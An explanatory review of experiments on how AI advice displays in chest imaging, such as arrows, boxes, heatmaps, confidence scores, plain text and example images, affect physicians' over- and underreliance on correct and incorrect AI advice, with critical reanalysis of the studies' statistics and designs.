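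Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident with the AI label, although their accuracy was not detectably higher. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, probably overstates the evidence, because each radiologist saw only one label. The comparison is therefore between two groups of around fifty people, however many ratings each person gave. The regression, which accounts for repeated ratings by the same person, estimates the label's effect across all physicians at 0.19 points, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.39). The researchers did not record reading time.

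### What agreement with correct advice can show

Since physicians could be wrong only by rejecting correct advice, the experiment measures only underreliance. It provides reasonable evidence that well-placed arrows reduce underreliance, which is a real benefit. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans without AI, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus annotations. Rejecting correct advice hurt performance more than following wrong advice did, and annotations reduced those rejections, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding. In *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, underreliance was also more common and more harmful than overreliance.

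The arrow experiment cannot show whether arrows increase or reduce overreliance, because all the advice in it was correct. Physicians agreed with the advice more when it came with an arrow, and there are two possible reasons. The arrow may have led them to look where it pointed and see the abnormality, in which case an arrow pointing at healthy lung should make wrong advice easier to reject. Or the arrow may have just made the advice look better founded, in which case physicians would accept wrong advice more readily too. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a study of skin images in which laypeople became more accurate with explanations largely because they deferred to the AI.

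The researchers recognise the problem and expect that their physicians would also have followed wrong advice. They reason that these physicians accepted correct advice without arrows about as often as the 2021 sample, many of whom had also accepted wrong advice. The comparison gave a p-value of 0.09, which is weak evidence that the two samples behaved alike. Because it covers only advice without arrows, it can't show whether arrows would have made physicians more likely to follow wrong advice.

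Studies that test explanations only on correct advice can overstate their benefit. In an experiment on a different task, *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students in China to choose drugs for patients described in text, with advice from a language model that was right 73% of the time. Written explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The overall gain was 3.3 points, but the study would have reported 6.3 if it had used only correct advice.

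For the arrows, one can at least calculate how much harm would cancel the benefit. Suppose arrows always raise the accuracy of internists and emergency physicians by 5.7 points when the advice is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, arrows would have to lower their accuracy by 51 points on the remaining cases to cancel that gain. A 13-point loss would be enough if the AI is right 70% of the time.

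## A box around the suspicious region when the AI is wrong

Researchers can test whether a mark on the image makes wrong advice more persuasive only by marking images on which the AI is wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) did this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, the pilot study of lung cancer detection with eight planted false positives and four planted false negatives. Their radiologists made fewer errors in the session with boxes. But when the AI was wrong, the drop in errors was statistically significant only on images that had no box, where it amounts to two or three readings.

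### Ninety X-rays, read four times

Six radiologists read the same 90 frontal chest X-rays in four sessions between September 2020 and January 2022. Half of the patients had a single lung tumour, confirmed by biopsy. The other half had no nodule or mass on a CT scan taken within two weeks of the X-ray. For each image, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Not asking for a CT for a patient with cancer counted as a false negative, and asking for one for a patient without cancer counted as a false positive.

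The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter read it aloud over a video call. There was no real AI. Atalay, a thoracic radiologist, had chosen the advice for each image, and it was identical in all three sessions. What changed was whether the radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and whether a box marked the suspicious region:

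- result kept, no box
- result deleted, no box
- result kept, with a box

Some radiologists did the "kept" session without boxes before the "deleted" one, and the others did them in reverse order. The session with boxes always came last. Sessions were at least a month apart, with an average gap of 114 days.

The researchers used a cover story to hide from the radiologists that the study was testing them rather than the software. They said that each session tested a different company's program, with an area under the curve above 0.85 (the sham advice scored 0.87). They also said, falsely, that the radiologists' performance would be compared with their colleagues'. One radiologist saw through part of the story and had not noticed whether results would be kept or deleted, so the analysis covers the other five. All six are also authors of the paper, but they learned of the deception only after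 the last session.

Bernstein and colleagues drew nearly square boxes with a thin white border, each covering between a sixth and a quarter of one lung. The box surrounded the tumour when the advice was right. For false positives, it surrounded crowded blood vessels or overlapping shadows that could pass for a lesion.

### Errors when the advice was wrong

Readers made many more errors when the AI's advice was wrong than when they had no advice. The table gives error rates, with 95% intervals, for the twelve images on which the AI gave wrong advice. Each p-value compares a session with the session without AI.

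| | Cancers missed (4 images) | False positives (8 images) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4 to 16.0) | 51.4% (19.4 to 82.3) |
| Kept, no box | 33.0% (21.5 to 46.9), p = 0.006 | 86.0% (67.5 to 94.8), p = 0.01 |
| Deleted, no box | 26.7% (17.7 to 38.1), p = 0.009 | 80.5% (59.0 to 92.2), p = 0.008 |
| Kept, with a box | 20.7% (9.4 to 39.6), p = 0.02 | 80.5% (52.7 to 93.8), p = 0.052 |

The rise in missed cancers is probably smaller than it looks, because Atalay chose the images from cases on which the radiologists had done well as a group in the first session. Suppose each of five radiologists would spot a certain faint tumour four times out of five. All five will spot it in 33% of sessions, and a researcher who selects the image after such a session will record an unaided error rate of 0% when the true rate is 20%. Something similar may have happened here, since Atalay selected small or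 subtle tumours, yet without AI the radiologists missed only 2.7% of them, compared with 11.7% of the other 41 cancers.

Bernstein and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the selection, arguing that radiologists are harder to mislead on images they read well, so wrong advice would do more damage in practice than in the study. Both effects may be present, and the data can't separate them. The selection matters less for the false positives, because the radiologists wanted a CT for about half of those eight patients even without AI.

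Other evidence suggests that a "normal" result from an AI makes readers miss cancers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British breast screening readers interpret 60 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial system that marks suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

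### Fewer misses on images without a box

In the two "kept" sessions, radiologists missed 33.0% of the four cancers in the session without boxes and 20.7% in the session with them (p = 0.04). This difference is odd because the radiologists saw the same display for these four patients in both sessions. A box appeared only when the advice was "Abnormal", and for these patients it was "Normal". Any effect of the boxes must therefore have come from seeing them on other images.

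Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes reduced cognitive load. In the last session, 49 of the 90 images had a box. If a box narrows the area to search, the radiologist tires less and has more attention left for the images without one, and so catches more of the AI's misses.

They recorded neither reading time nor eye movements, so they could not check whether boxes saved effort. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) recorded both in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, with three radiologists and 180 chest X-rays. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists' eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lung area. This suggests boxes add work, though all three radiologists read the images with boxes first and may simply have been quicker the second time.

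The same experiment included 12 images in which the simulated AI had missed a lesion and drawn no box. Across the three radiologists, 17 of 36 readings of these images were correct in the session with boxes, compared with 20 of 36 in the session without AI. One radiologist, who almost always followed the boxes, accounts for the drop, with 2 of 12 correct instead of 8. Because the comparison is with reading without AI, it doesn't isolate the effect of the boxes, but there is no sign that needing less attention for some images let the radiologists give more to others.

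Evidence from mammography gives the cognitive-load idea a little more support. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers and colleagues, 2025), radiologists with AI support looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent longer looking at the lesion. Their reading time did not detectably change, so they seem to have shifted their effort within each image without saving any for the next one. In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Belde, Kapaj and colleagues), six residents searched less systematically when an AI marked the images, while the way six expert radiologists searched did not change significantly.

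### The session with boxes always came last

A simpler explanation is that the radiologists had more practice by the fourth session. They had already read every image three times, twice with the same advice. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, recommend that half the readers start with each condition, so that memory of the images favours neither. Bernstein and colleagues put the boxes last because radiologists who had seen them might remember their locations in later sessions.

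The radiologists probably did not recall individual images. Haygood and colleagues cite research in which readers had no conscious memory of images after 50 days, and the average gap here was more than twice that. A more general practice effect is harder to rule out. The radiologists may have become better at finding small tumours on a single frontal view, or warier of programs that had already labelled visible tumours "Normal" in two sessions.

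Neither explanation fits the rest of the data especially well. Extra attention and extra practice should both have improved accuracy on the 37 normal images for which the advice was correctly "Normal", since these also had no box. But accuracy on them was 89.7% in the session without boxes and 90.7% in the session with them (p = 0.97). This is only weak evidence against either explanation, because a more thorough search can also turn up harmless shadows.

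The difference between reading with and without boxes may be due to chance. Five radiologists reading four images make 20 readings per session, so the two percentages correspond to about seven missed cancers without boxes and four with them, though they are estimates from a regression model and don't convert exactly into whole readings. If only three readings changed, all for the better, a simple paired test would give a p-value of 0.25, so the published 0.04 depends heavily on the statistical model. The same rough test gives a p-value of about 0.03 or lower for the rise from zero or one missed cancer without AI to seven with AI but no boxes, although that comparison has the selection problem.

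A larger mammography experiment has the same weakness in the order of its readings. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues gave six radiologists 200 examinations without AI, then with AI advice, and finally with advice plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the advice came before the radiologist's own decision, radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings without heatmaps and 32 of 180 with them. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the radiologists were reading the same cases for the third time when they saw the heatmaps, and may have improved without them.

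### When the box marks healthy lung

In the eight false positives, the box surrounded healthy lung, so these cases directly test whether a box makes wrong advice more persuasive. Radiologists asked for an unnecessary CT in 86.0% of these readings without a box and 80.5% with one, or about 34 and 32 readings out of 40 (p = 0.19). Bernstein and colleagues correctly report in the results that the difference was not significant. However, they write in the key points at the top of the paper that both false negatives and false positives decreased when the AI outlined the suspicious region, so anyone who reads only the key points will come away with a finding that the experiment did not establish.

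The experiment also doesn't show that boxes are harmless when they are wrong. Without a box, the radiologists already followed the false alarm so often that the rate could have risen by at most 14 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase in overreliance. Other experiments have found such an increase with marks on the image. Taib and colleagues did see specificity improve, from 21% without AI to 39% with it, on the cases their system had wrongly flagged. But their AI session also came second, and they had no session with unmarked advice.

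The benefit of boxes is easier to believe when the advice was right. For the 41 cancers with correct advice, the radiologists asked for a CT in 88.3% of readings without AI, 95.1% with unboxed advice (interval 89.5 to 97.8) and 97.8% with a box (94.6 to 99.1; p < 0.001 for adding the box). The box lay on the tumour and could have drawn a radiologist's eye to it. But the radiologists answered only yes or no, so some may have asked for a CT because of the box without recognising the tumour.

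Converting the percentages into numbers of readings shows where the errors disappeared. The conversion is approximate, and both AI columns are for sessions in which the result would be kept.

| Errors | Readings | No AI | AI, no box | AI, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, advice right | 205 | 24 | 10 | 5 |
| Cancer, advice wrong | 20 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Normal, advice right | 185 | 42 | 19 | 17 |
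| Normal, advice wrong | 40 | 21 | 34 | 32 |

The radiologists made about 12 fewer errors in 450 readings with boxes than without, and nearly half of that reduction came from cancers the AI had correctly flagged. Even advice without boxes reduced total errors, despite the planted mistakes. But half of these patients had cancer. Cancer is much rarer among ordinary outpatients, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of the errors there.

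### Keeping the AI's result on file

The experimenter also told the radiologists in one session that the company deleted the AI's result after each reading, and in another that the result would stay in the patient's file. When told the result would be kept, they had more false positives (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers (33.0% against 26.7%), but that difference was not significant (p = 0.13). The order of these two sessions varied between radiologists, so practice is less likely to explain these differences than those for the boxes. The differences are just as small as those for the boxes, at about two readings out of 40 for false positives and one out of 20 for missed cancers.

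The false-positive rates happen to be the same as in the comparison of boxes, 86.0% and 80.5%, but only the difference for deleting the record is significant, because the estimate for the session with boxes was less precise. The two p-values therefore don't show that deleting the record is more effective than drawing a box.

Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists agree with an AI on the record because that seems legally safer. Grayson Baird, the study's statistician, said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023) that a radiologist may be right to disagree a hundred times, but a lawyer can use the one mistaken disagreement because it is in the file. Nobody could be sued in the experiment, so real records might have a stronger effect.

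The same group later tested the legal assumption on more than 1,300 members of the public acting as jurors. In the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). Bettelheim also notes that there are few court precedents.

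So radiologists run a legal risk mainly when they dismiss an "abnormal" result, and risk little by ordering a CT despite a "normal" one. If fear of lawsuits explains the effect of the record, keeping it should mostly increase false positives, which is where the significant difference appeared. But missed cancers rose by about as many percentage points, so the experiment can't confirm this pattern.

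How the radiologist works with the AI also affects the blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors and the same brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's flag already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. In the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists saw the advice from the start and never recorded their own opinion first. No session combined boxes with a deleted record, so it is unknown whether a box would affect radiologists who have no record to worry about.

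## Heatmaps, outlines and plain text compared

The experiments with arrows and boxes used advice that the researchers had written themselves. In two experiments from 2023, radiologists saw the real output of commercial detection software, including its mistakes, and the researchers changed only how that output was displayed. The results seem to favour plain text in one experiment and putting as much as possible on the image in the other.

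### Text, score and overlay

*Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) compared three displays of AI results in a study in Melbourne. Ten radiologists, two of them still in training, looked for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays, either without AI or with one of the displays, with a four-week washout. The software, made by Annalise.ai, can report 124 findings. The simplest display gave the AI's result as text, the second added a confidence score, and the third also added an overlay showing where the finding was. The score and overlay appeared only when the AI reported a finding.

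Tang and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random X-ray with a nodule as more suspicious than a random normal one. The p-values are for comparisons between each display and reading without AI.

| Display | Area under the curve | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | |
| Text | 0.87 | < 0.001 |
| Text and score | 0.77 | 0.46 |
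| Text, score and overlay | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Only the text display brought a significant improvement, but eight of the ten radiologists preferred the fullest display. In Royal Melbourne Hospital's *Artificial intelligence changes the way radiologists read scans*, Tang warns against designing displays simply around what users like. Users' preferences seem fairly stable, since the radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* also named the heatmap and the confidence level as the most essential features.

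Each display in the table adds one element to the one before it. The figure fell from 0.87 to 0.77 when the score was added, then rose to 0.80 when the overlay was added. Only the last step isolates the effect of the overlay, and it was an improvement, so the table doesn't support the conclusion that marking the image does harm.

A score could plausibly do harm, because adding "30%" to the label "nodule" gives the radiologist a reason to stop looking for one. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues also got worse when the AI gave a probability in the middle of the scale.

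The estimates are too imprecise to say much more. Text alone raised the area under the curve by 0.05 and text with a score lowered it by 0.05, but the p-values are below 0.001 and 0.46. For both to be right, the second estimate must be at least four times less precise than the first, perhaps because the score helped some radiologists and misled others. Working back from the p-values gives rough 95% intervals for the change from reading without AI:

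- between 0.02 and 0.08 for text
- between −0.18 and 0.08 for text with a score
- between −0.11 and 0.07 for the fullest display

These limits are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but they don't rule out that the fullest display is about as good as plain text. Showing that text is better would require comparing the two displays directly, and these p-values don't come from such a comparison.

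Accounts of the experiment disagree on the number of abnormal images. According to the published abstract, 81 X-rays showed nodules confirmed by tissue samples, and CT confirmed that the other 59 were normal. The software maker's summary of a conference poster, Tang's *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (2023), reverses the numbers, listing 81 negative and 59 positive cases. The abstract is more likely to be right because it states how the researchers established each group. The discrepancy has little effect on the result because the area under the curve doesn't depend on the share of abnormal images.

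Gill, Rainey and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence user interface preferences in radiology*, state that an AI vendor funded the experiment, but Tang and colleagues declared no funding for it. Gill and colleagues found only six studies of what users prefer in such displays, none with more than 17 participants.

### Outline, heatmap or both

*Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), a study from Seoul, compared three ways of marking the image. Five trainee radiologists read X-rays from 249 patients who had come to an emergency department with acute respiratory symptoms. A thoracic radiologist set the reference standard with the help of CT scans and judged 162 of the X-rays abnormal.

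The software, from the Korean company Lunit, looks for nodules, pneumothorax and abnormal white areas in the lung. It gives each suspected abnormality a confidence score from 0 to 100% and marks those that score at least 15%. The three displays present nearly the same information:

- The outline is a colourless line around the abnormality, with the score beside it as a number.
- The heatmap covers the abnormality with a colour that stands for the score, from blue for low to red for high.
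- The combined display shows the line, the colour and the number.

The colours on this heatmap show the reader where to look and how seriously to take each finding. Hong and colleagues warn that a reader may pass over an abnormality with a score of 20% because it gets a blue patch. An outline looks the same at 20% as at 90%, apart from the number, so the reader is more likely to check the region before dismissing it. Hong and colleagues think this matters because the software's confidence is a poor guide to the probability that an abnormality is present. They argue that combining the heatmap with an outline lets colour draw attention to strong findings while the outline keeps weak ones from being neglected.

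Each trainee read every X-ray three times, once with each display, at least a month apart. The order of the displays was random for each trainee and each X-ray, so practice could not give any display an advantage. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, the boxes always came last, so practice could have favoured them.

| | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Share of abnormalities found |
|---|---|---|---|
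| Trainees with outline | 68.2% | 75.2% | 63.9% |
| Trainees with heatmap | 70.3% | 76.5% | 66.8% |
| Trainees with both | 71.5% | 77.0% | 67.5% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 77.8% | 81.4% |

An abnormal X-ray counted towards sensitivity only if the trainee correctly identified at least one of its main abnormalities, so simply calling more images abnormal would not have raised it. Specificity was between 89.0% and 89.4% with all three displays.

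The combined display beat the outline on sensitivity (p = 0.007), accuracy (p = 0.037) and the share of abnormalities found (p = 0.004). The heatmap beat the outline only on the share of abnormalities found (p = 0.043). Three displays and four measures make twelve comparisons, so the two p-values around 0.04 are weak evidence, though the smaller ones are stronger. The differences are also small. Sensitivity was higher with the combined display than with the outline by about five X-rays per trainee out of 162.

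The results neither confirm nor rule out that readers neglect faint marks. If this were a serious problem, the heatmap should have done worse than the outline, but it did slightly better. Colour may have drawn enough attention to strong findings to outweigh some neglected weak ones, but the averages can't show whether it did. The combined display beat the heatmap by 1.2 points in sensitivity, as expected if readers neglect faint marks, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

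All five trainees are co-authors of the paper. Three of them liked the combined display best, so preference roughly matched performance here. They also rated it the most tiring to look at.

### What the trainees did with the marks

The AI alone was more sensitive than the trainees were with any display. It correctly flagged about 137 of the 162 abnormal X-rays, while the average trainee got 116 right with the combined display and about 110 with the outline. The average trainee must therefore have rejected at least 21 correct detections marked on the screen even with the best display, and at least 26 with the outline. Changing the display reduced this underreliance only a little.

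The AI also flagged about 26 of the 87 normal X-rays, so accepting every mark would have led to false positives. The trainees called only nine or ten of those 87 abnormal, so they must have rejected well over half of the false marks. Their specificity barely changed between displays, so using a more eye-catching display does not seem to have made false marks more persuasive. But all three displays in Seoul marked the image, so comparing them would not reveal an increase in overreliance common to all three.

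### Why Melbourne and Seoul seem to disagree

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. All three displays in Seoul showed both location and confidence, but only the fullest display in Melbourne did. The one comparison in Melbourne that added a mark to an otherwise identical display went in the same direction as the Seoul results. Hong and colleagues tested neither a text display nor unaided reading in Seoul, so their trainees might have done better or worse with plain text, and their results can't contradict Melbourne's high figure for it.

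The overlay may have helped less in Melbourne than it could have because Tang and colleagues gave radiologists only 25 seconds per X-ray, which they acknowledge may have limited the use of the more complex displays. In an eye-tracking experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, the slowest quarter of one of the three radiologists' readings took at least 25.6 seconds each when the lesion was correctly boxed, and at least 15.2 seconds each when the same X-rays had no boxes. A 25-second limit would have cut this radiologist off much more often with boxes than without. Gill and colleagues also cite a Canadian study in which heatmaps lengthened reporting time by 33%. But the time limit can't easily explain why the score did so badly, since a number takes hardly any time to read.

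The readers and the task differed too. The ten radiologists in Melbourne, eight of them fully qualified, were looking for one kind of abnormality. An experienced radiologist who reads that there is a nodule can often find it without a mark. The trainees in Seoul were in their first three years and had to describe up to three abnormalities of several kinds, so being shown where to look was more useful to them.

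The choice of measure may also matter. A confidence score can make a radiologist more or less suspicious of an image without changing the decision to report it. The area under the curve can reflect that change in suspicion, but the sensitivity measured in Seoul depends only on the decision. To tell these possible reasons apart, researchers would have to give trainees and qualified radiologists the same displays, including plain text, with no time limit.

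### A stronger and a weaker AI

Some of the same researchers in Seoul also ran an experiment that varied the quality of the AI. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) describes the work, by Chang Min Park, Jong Hyuk Lee and colleagues. Twenty thoracic radiologists and ten residents read 120 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, without AI. The researchers then divided the readers into two equally accurate groups, who read the same X-rays again with AI. One group used an AI trained on all the training data and the other used a version trained on a tenth of it, but the readers didn't know there were two versions. The AI marked suspected nodules with a map that ran from blue to red as the probability rose.

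Based on the published accuracy at each level of difficulty, the stronger AI was right on about 88% of the X-rays and the weaker one on about 77%. The gap was widest on X-rays of intermediate difficulty, where the stronger AI was right on 85% and the weaker one on 45%.

The area under the curve rose from 0.77 to 0.82 for readers with the stronger AI and stayed at 0.75 for readers with the weaker AI. Both groups were seeing the X-rays for the second time, so practice can't explain why only one group improved.

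Readers dropped their original decision and followed the stronger AI in 224 of 334 cases (67%) and the weaker one in 229 of 386 (59%). The totals are presumably the readings in which the AI contradicted the reader. The 95% interval for the difference would be about 1 to 15 percentage points if every reading were independent, but the real uncertainty is larger because each reader contributed many readings.

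Park attributes the difference to trust, suggesting that people are more susceptible to an AI that performs well. But readers could have behaved this way without forming an overall opinion of the AI, because the stronger AI presumably made more correct suggestions, and a mark on a real tumour is easier to accept than a mark on healthy lung. It is more striking that readers changed their minds in most disagreements with the weaker AI, which had the same kind of map.

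RSNA gives an example of each. A thoracic radiologist with 16 years of experience had called an X-ray normal. The stronger AI marked a suspected cancer low in the right lung with 89% confidence, and the radiologist correctly changed the reading. The patient had a 6.8-centimetre tumour. Another thoracic radiologist, with 17 years of experience, had correctly marked a 3-centimetre tumour in the right upper lung, but withdrew the diagnosis after the weaker AI called the X-ray normal. The AI had found nothing in this second case, so no mark could have helped.

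Park concludes that AI helps radiologists only if it performs at least as well as they do. Two AIs are not enough to establish such a threshold, and the weaker one, which didn't help readers, may not have been below it. It found about 57% of the cancers, while readers in the other group found 53% on their own.

### When the heatmap is the only output

A much more common design compares reading without AI to reading with AI and a heatmap. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, with six intensive care physicians (three specialists and three residents) at the University of Tokyo Hospital. The physicians looked for pneumothorax on X-rays of patients lying on their backs, which makes trapped air hard to see. They recorded a diagnosis for each X-ray, then immediately saw the same image with the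 AI's heatmap and recorded a final diagnosis. CT scans provided the correct answers.

| | Without AI | With heatmap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, sensitivity | 46.8% | 57.3% | < 0.001 |
| Residents, specificity | 96.7% | 96.2% | 0.59 |
| Specialists, sensitivity | 65.6% | 68.0% | 0.32 |
| Specialists, specificity | 90.9% | 95.6% | 0.02 |

The residents clearly found more cases, but the heatmap may not be the reason. The software shows its result as a heatmap, and a line of text such as "abnormality, right lung" might have helped them just as much. The residents also looked at the X-ray again before their second diagnosis. Some of the improvement may have come from looking again, since nobody took a second look without the AI for comparison.

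The software detects nodules, pneumothorax and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but this heatmap uses the same colours for all three. A physician who sees a red patch still has to work out which finding it marks, whereas text would name the finding.

Nakamura and colleagues attribute the specialists' lack of improvement in sensitivity to a ceiling effect. That fits the large pneumothoraces, of which the specialists found 94.4% unaided, but not the overall figure, since they missed about a third of all cases. A likelier reason is that the AI detected only 61.0% of cases on its own.

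The specialists' gain in specificity is the hardest result to attribute to the heatmap. Specialists can improve specificity only by withdrawing false alarms. The AI wrongly signalled a pneumothorax on only 19 of the 340 healthy sides of the chest that Nakamura and colleagues examined, so specialists probably withdrew most of their false alarms after looking for a coloured patch and finding none.

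## Boxes on the image against typical example images

A program can also justify its diagnosis by showing a typical example of the disease next to the patient's X-ray. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared such examples with boxes on the X-ray in an experiment with 220 physicians, published in *Radiology* in November 2024. Unlike the 2023 arrow experiment, it included wrong advice. When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes made the correct diagnosis more often than those shown typical images. When it was wrong, both groups did badly, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. Yet RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) opens by warning that physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray. The warning is based on a measure called simple trust, which combines how far physicians followed the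 advice with how quickly they did so.

### From the first look to the final diagnosis

The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 internists and emergency physicians in the United States. Most were still in training, and the median time in practice was three years. Prinster and colleagues excluded another 54 people for missing attention checks. The physicians worked through the eight vignettes from the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, and again each received right advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. The study presented the advice as coming from ChestAId, an AI said to perform about as well as experts. There was no AI, and three radiologists on the team had drawn the boxes and chosen the example images.

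Each physician saw only one kind of explanation. Judging by the number of readings, about 98 physicians saw boxes and about 122 saw typical images. Each piece of advice also came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%. The researchers drew these scores at random, so advice with 90% confidence was no more likely to be right than advice with 70%, but the physicians did not know this.

For the 63-year-old man with a cough, the physician first reads his short history and examines the X-ray in a viewer with the usual tools, without any advice. When the physician is ready to continue, the diagnosis "right upper lobe pneumonia" appears next to the X-ray, with supporting findings and a confidence of, say, 88%. Physicians in one group see a box around the white area, while those in the other group see another patient's X-ray with a classic right upper lobe pneumonia and a text explaining that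 the AI found the two images similar. Physicians in both groups can reopen the viewer at any time.

The physician then accepts the AI's text as it is, modifies it, or rejects it and writes the diagnosis from scratch. Finally, the physician states how confident they are and rates how useful the advice was.

When the advice for this patient was right, 72 of 77 physicians with a box and 93 of 97 with a typical image correctly diagnosed pneumonia. When the advice was wrong, it suggested pulmonary venous congestion, in which blood backs up in the veins of the lungs. Even so, 10 of 21 physicians with a box and 14 of 24 with a typical image diagnosed pneumonia. Physicians resisted wrong advice better in this case than in any other.

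Two details of the procedure could affect how often physicians follow the AI. Rejecting the advice takes more work than accepting it, which favours acceptance in both groups. Physicians also look at the X-ray before they see the advice, which might protect them from anchoring on it. But they don't have to commit to a diagnosis at that stage, so someone who has only glanced at the image can still adopt the AI's answer.

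### Accuracy with right and wrong advice

The intervals in the table are approximate 95% intervals that treat every reading as independent.

| | Boxes | Typical images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | 7.5 points (4 to 11) |
| Advice wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) | −2.5 points (−11 to 6) |

When the advice was right, boxes had a regression coefficient of 0.86 relative to typical images (p < 0.001), which multiplies the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.4. The raw counts give a factor of 2.2, so adjusting for age, experience and other traits changed little. When the advice was wrong, the coefficient was −0.23 (p = 0.39), which multiplies the odds by 0.8. The plausible range for this factor, calculated from the p-value, is 0.5 to 1.3.

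The article understates the standard errors of its percentages. It gives the 23.6% a standard error of 1.0 points, but with 191 readings it should be about 3.1. The printed values match a calculation that divides by the square root of all 1,735 readings in the experiment instead of the number in each condition. The p-values come from the regression models, so this mistake shouldn't affect them.

The effect of boxes on accuracy differed significantly between right and wrong advice (interaction coefficient 1.09, p = 0.01). This interaction would appear even if boxes helped with right advice and made no difference with wrong advice, so it doesn't prove that boxes do harm when the AI is wrong.

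The arrow experiment left open whether a mark helps physicians see the abnormality or just makes them more willing to agree with the advice. These results slightly favor the first explanation. If boxes only made physicians more willing to agree, they should have increased agreement with wrong advice about as much as with right advice. That would have divided the odds of a correct diagnosis under wrong advice by 2.4, cutting accuracy from 26% to about 13%. Observed accuracy was 23.6%, with a plausible range of roughly 14% to 32%, which just excludes 13%.

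This test is rough because physicians could reject the wrong advice and still be counted as inaccurate. Prinster and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate only if it was the correct one, so physicians who rejected the AI's mistake but made a different one counted as wrong, whereas in 2021 they had counted as right. This probably explains much of why accuracy under wrong advice was far lower here, at about 25%, than in 2021. It also means that not all of the 146 incorrect diagnoses made with boxes under wrong advice are cases of overreliance.

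With three-quarters of the advice right, physicians were correct in 75.7% of readings with boxes and 70.7% with typical images. If the differences in the table are accurate, boxes would give better overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. Even if boxes lowered accuracy under wrong advice by 11 points, the lower end of the interval, they would still give better overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 60% of the time. These comparisons count every error equally, although missing a pneumothorax is usually worse than reporting a pneumonia that isn't there.

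### Two patients account for most of the gain

Each physician saw each patient only once, with either right or wrong advice, so the right-advice and wrong-advice counts for a single case come from different physicians. Three of the eight cases show how much the effect of a box varied.

| True diagnosis | AI's advice | Correct with boxes | Correct with typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rib fracture | Rib fracture | 45 of 70 (64%) | 42 of 91 (46%) |
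| Rib fracture | Lung nodule | 6 of 27 (22%) | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| Hiatus hernia | Hiatus hernia | 71 of 73 (97%) | 78 of 97 (80%) |
| Hiatus hernia | Normal | 5 of 23 (22%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Normal | Normal | 66 of 70 (94%) | 85 of 94 (90%) |
| Normal | Pneumonia | 6 of 28 (21%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |

A hiatus hernia is a part of the stomach that has slipped up through the diaphragm. On a frontal X-ray it lies behind the heart, where physicians often overlook abnormalities. The fracture is a small break in one of many ribs, and Gaube and colleagues suspected that physicians had mistaken overlapping ribs for a nodule. In both cases, a box shows where the abnormality is on the patient's X-ray, while a typical image shows only what it looks like, and the physician still has to find it, possibly in a different place.

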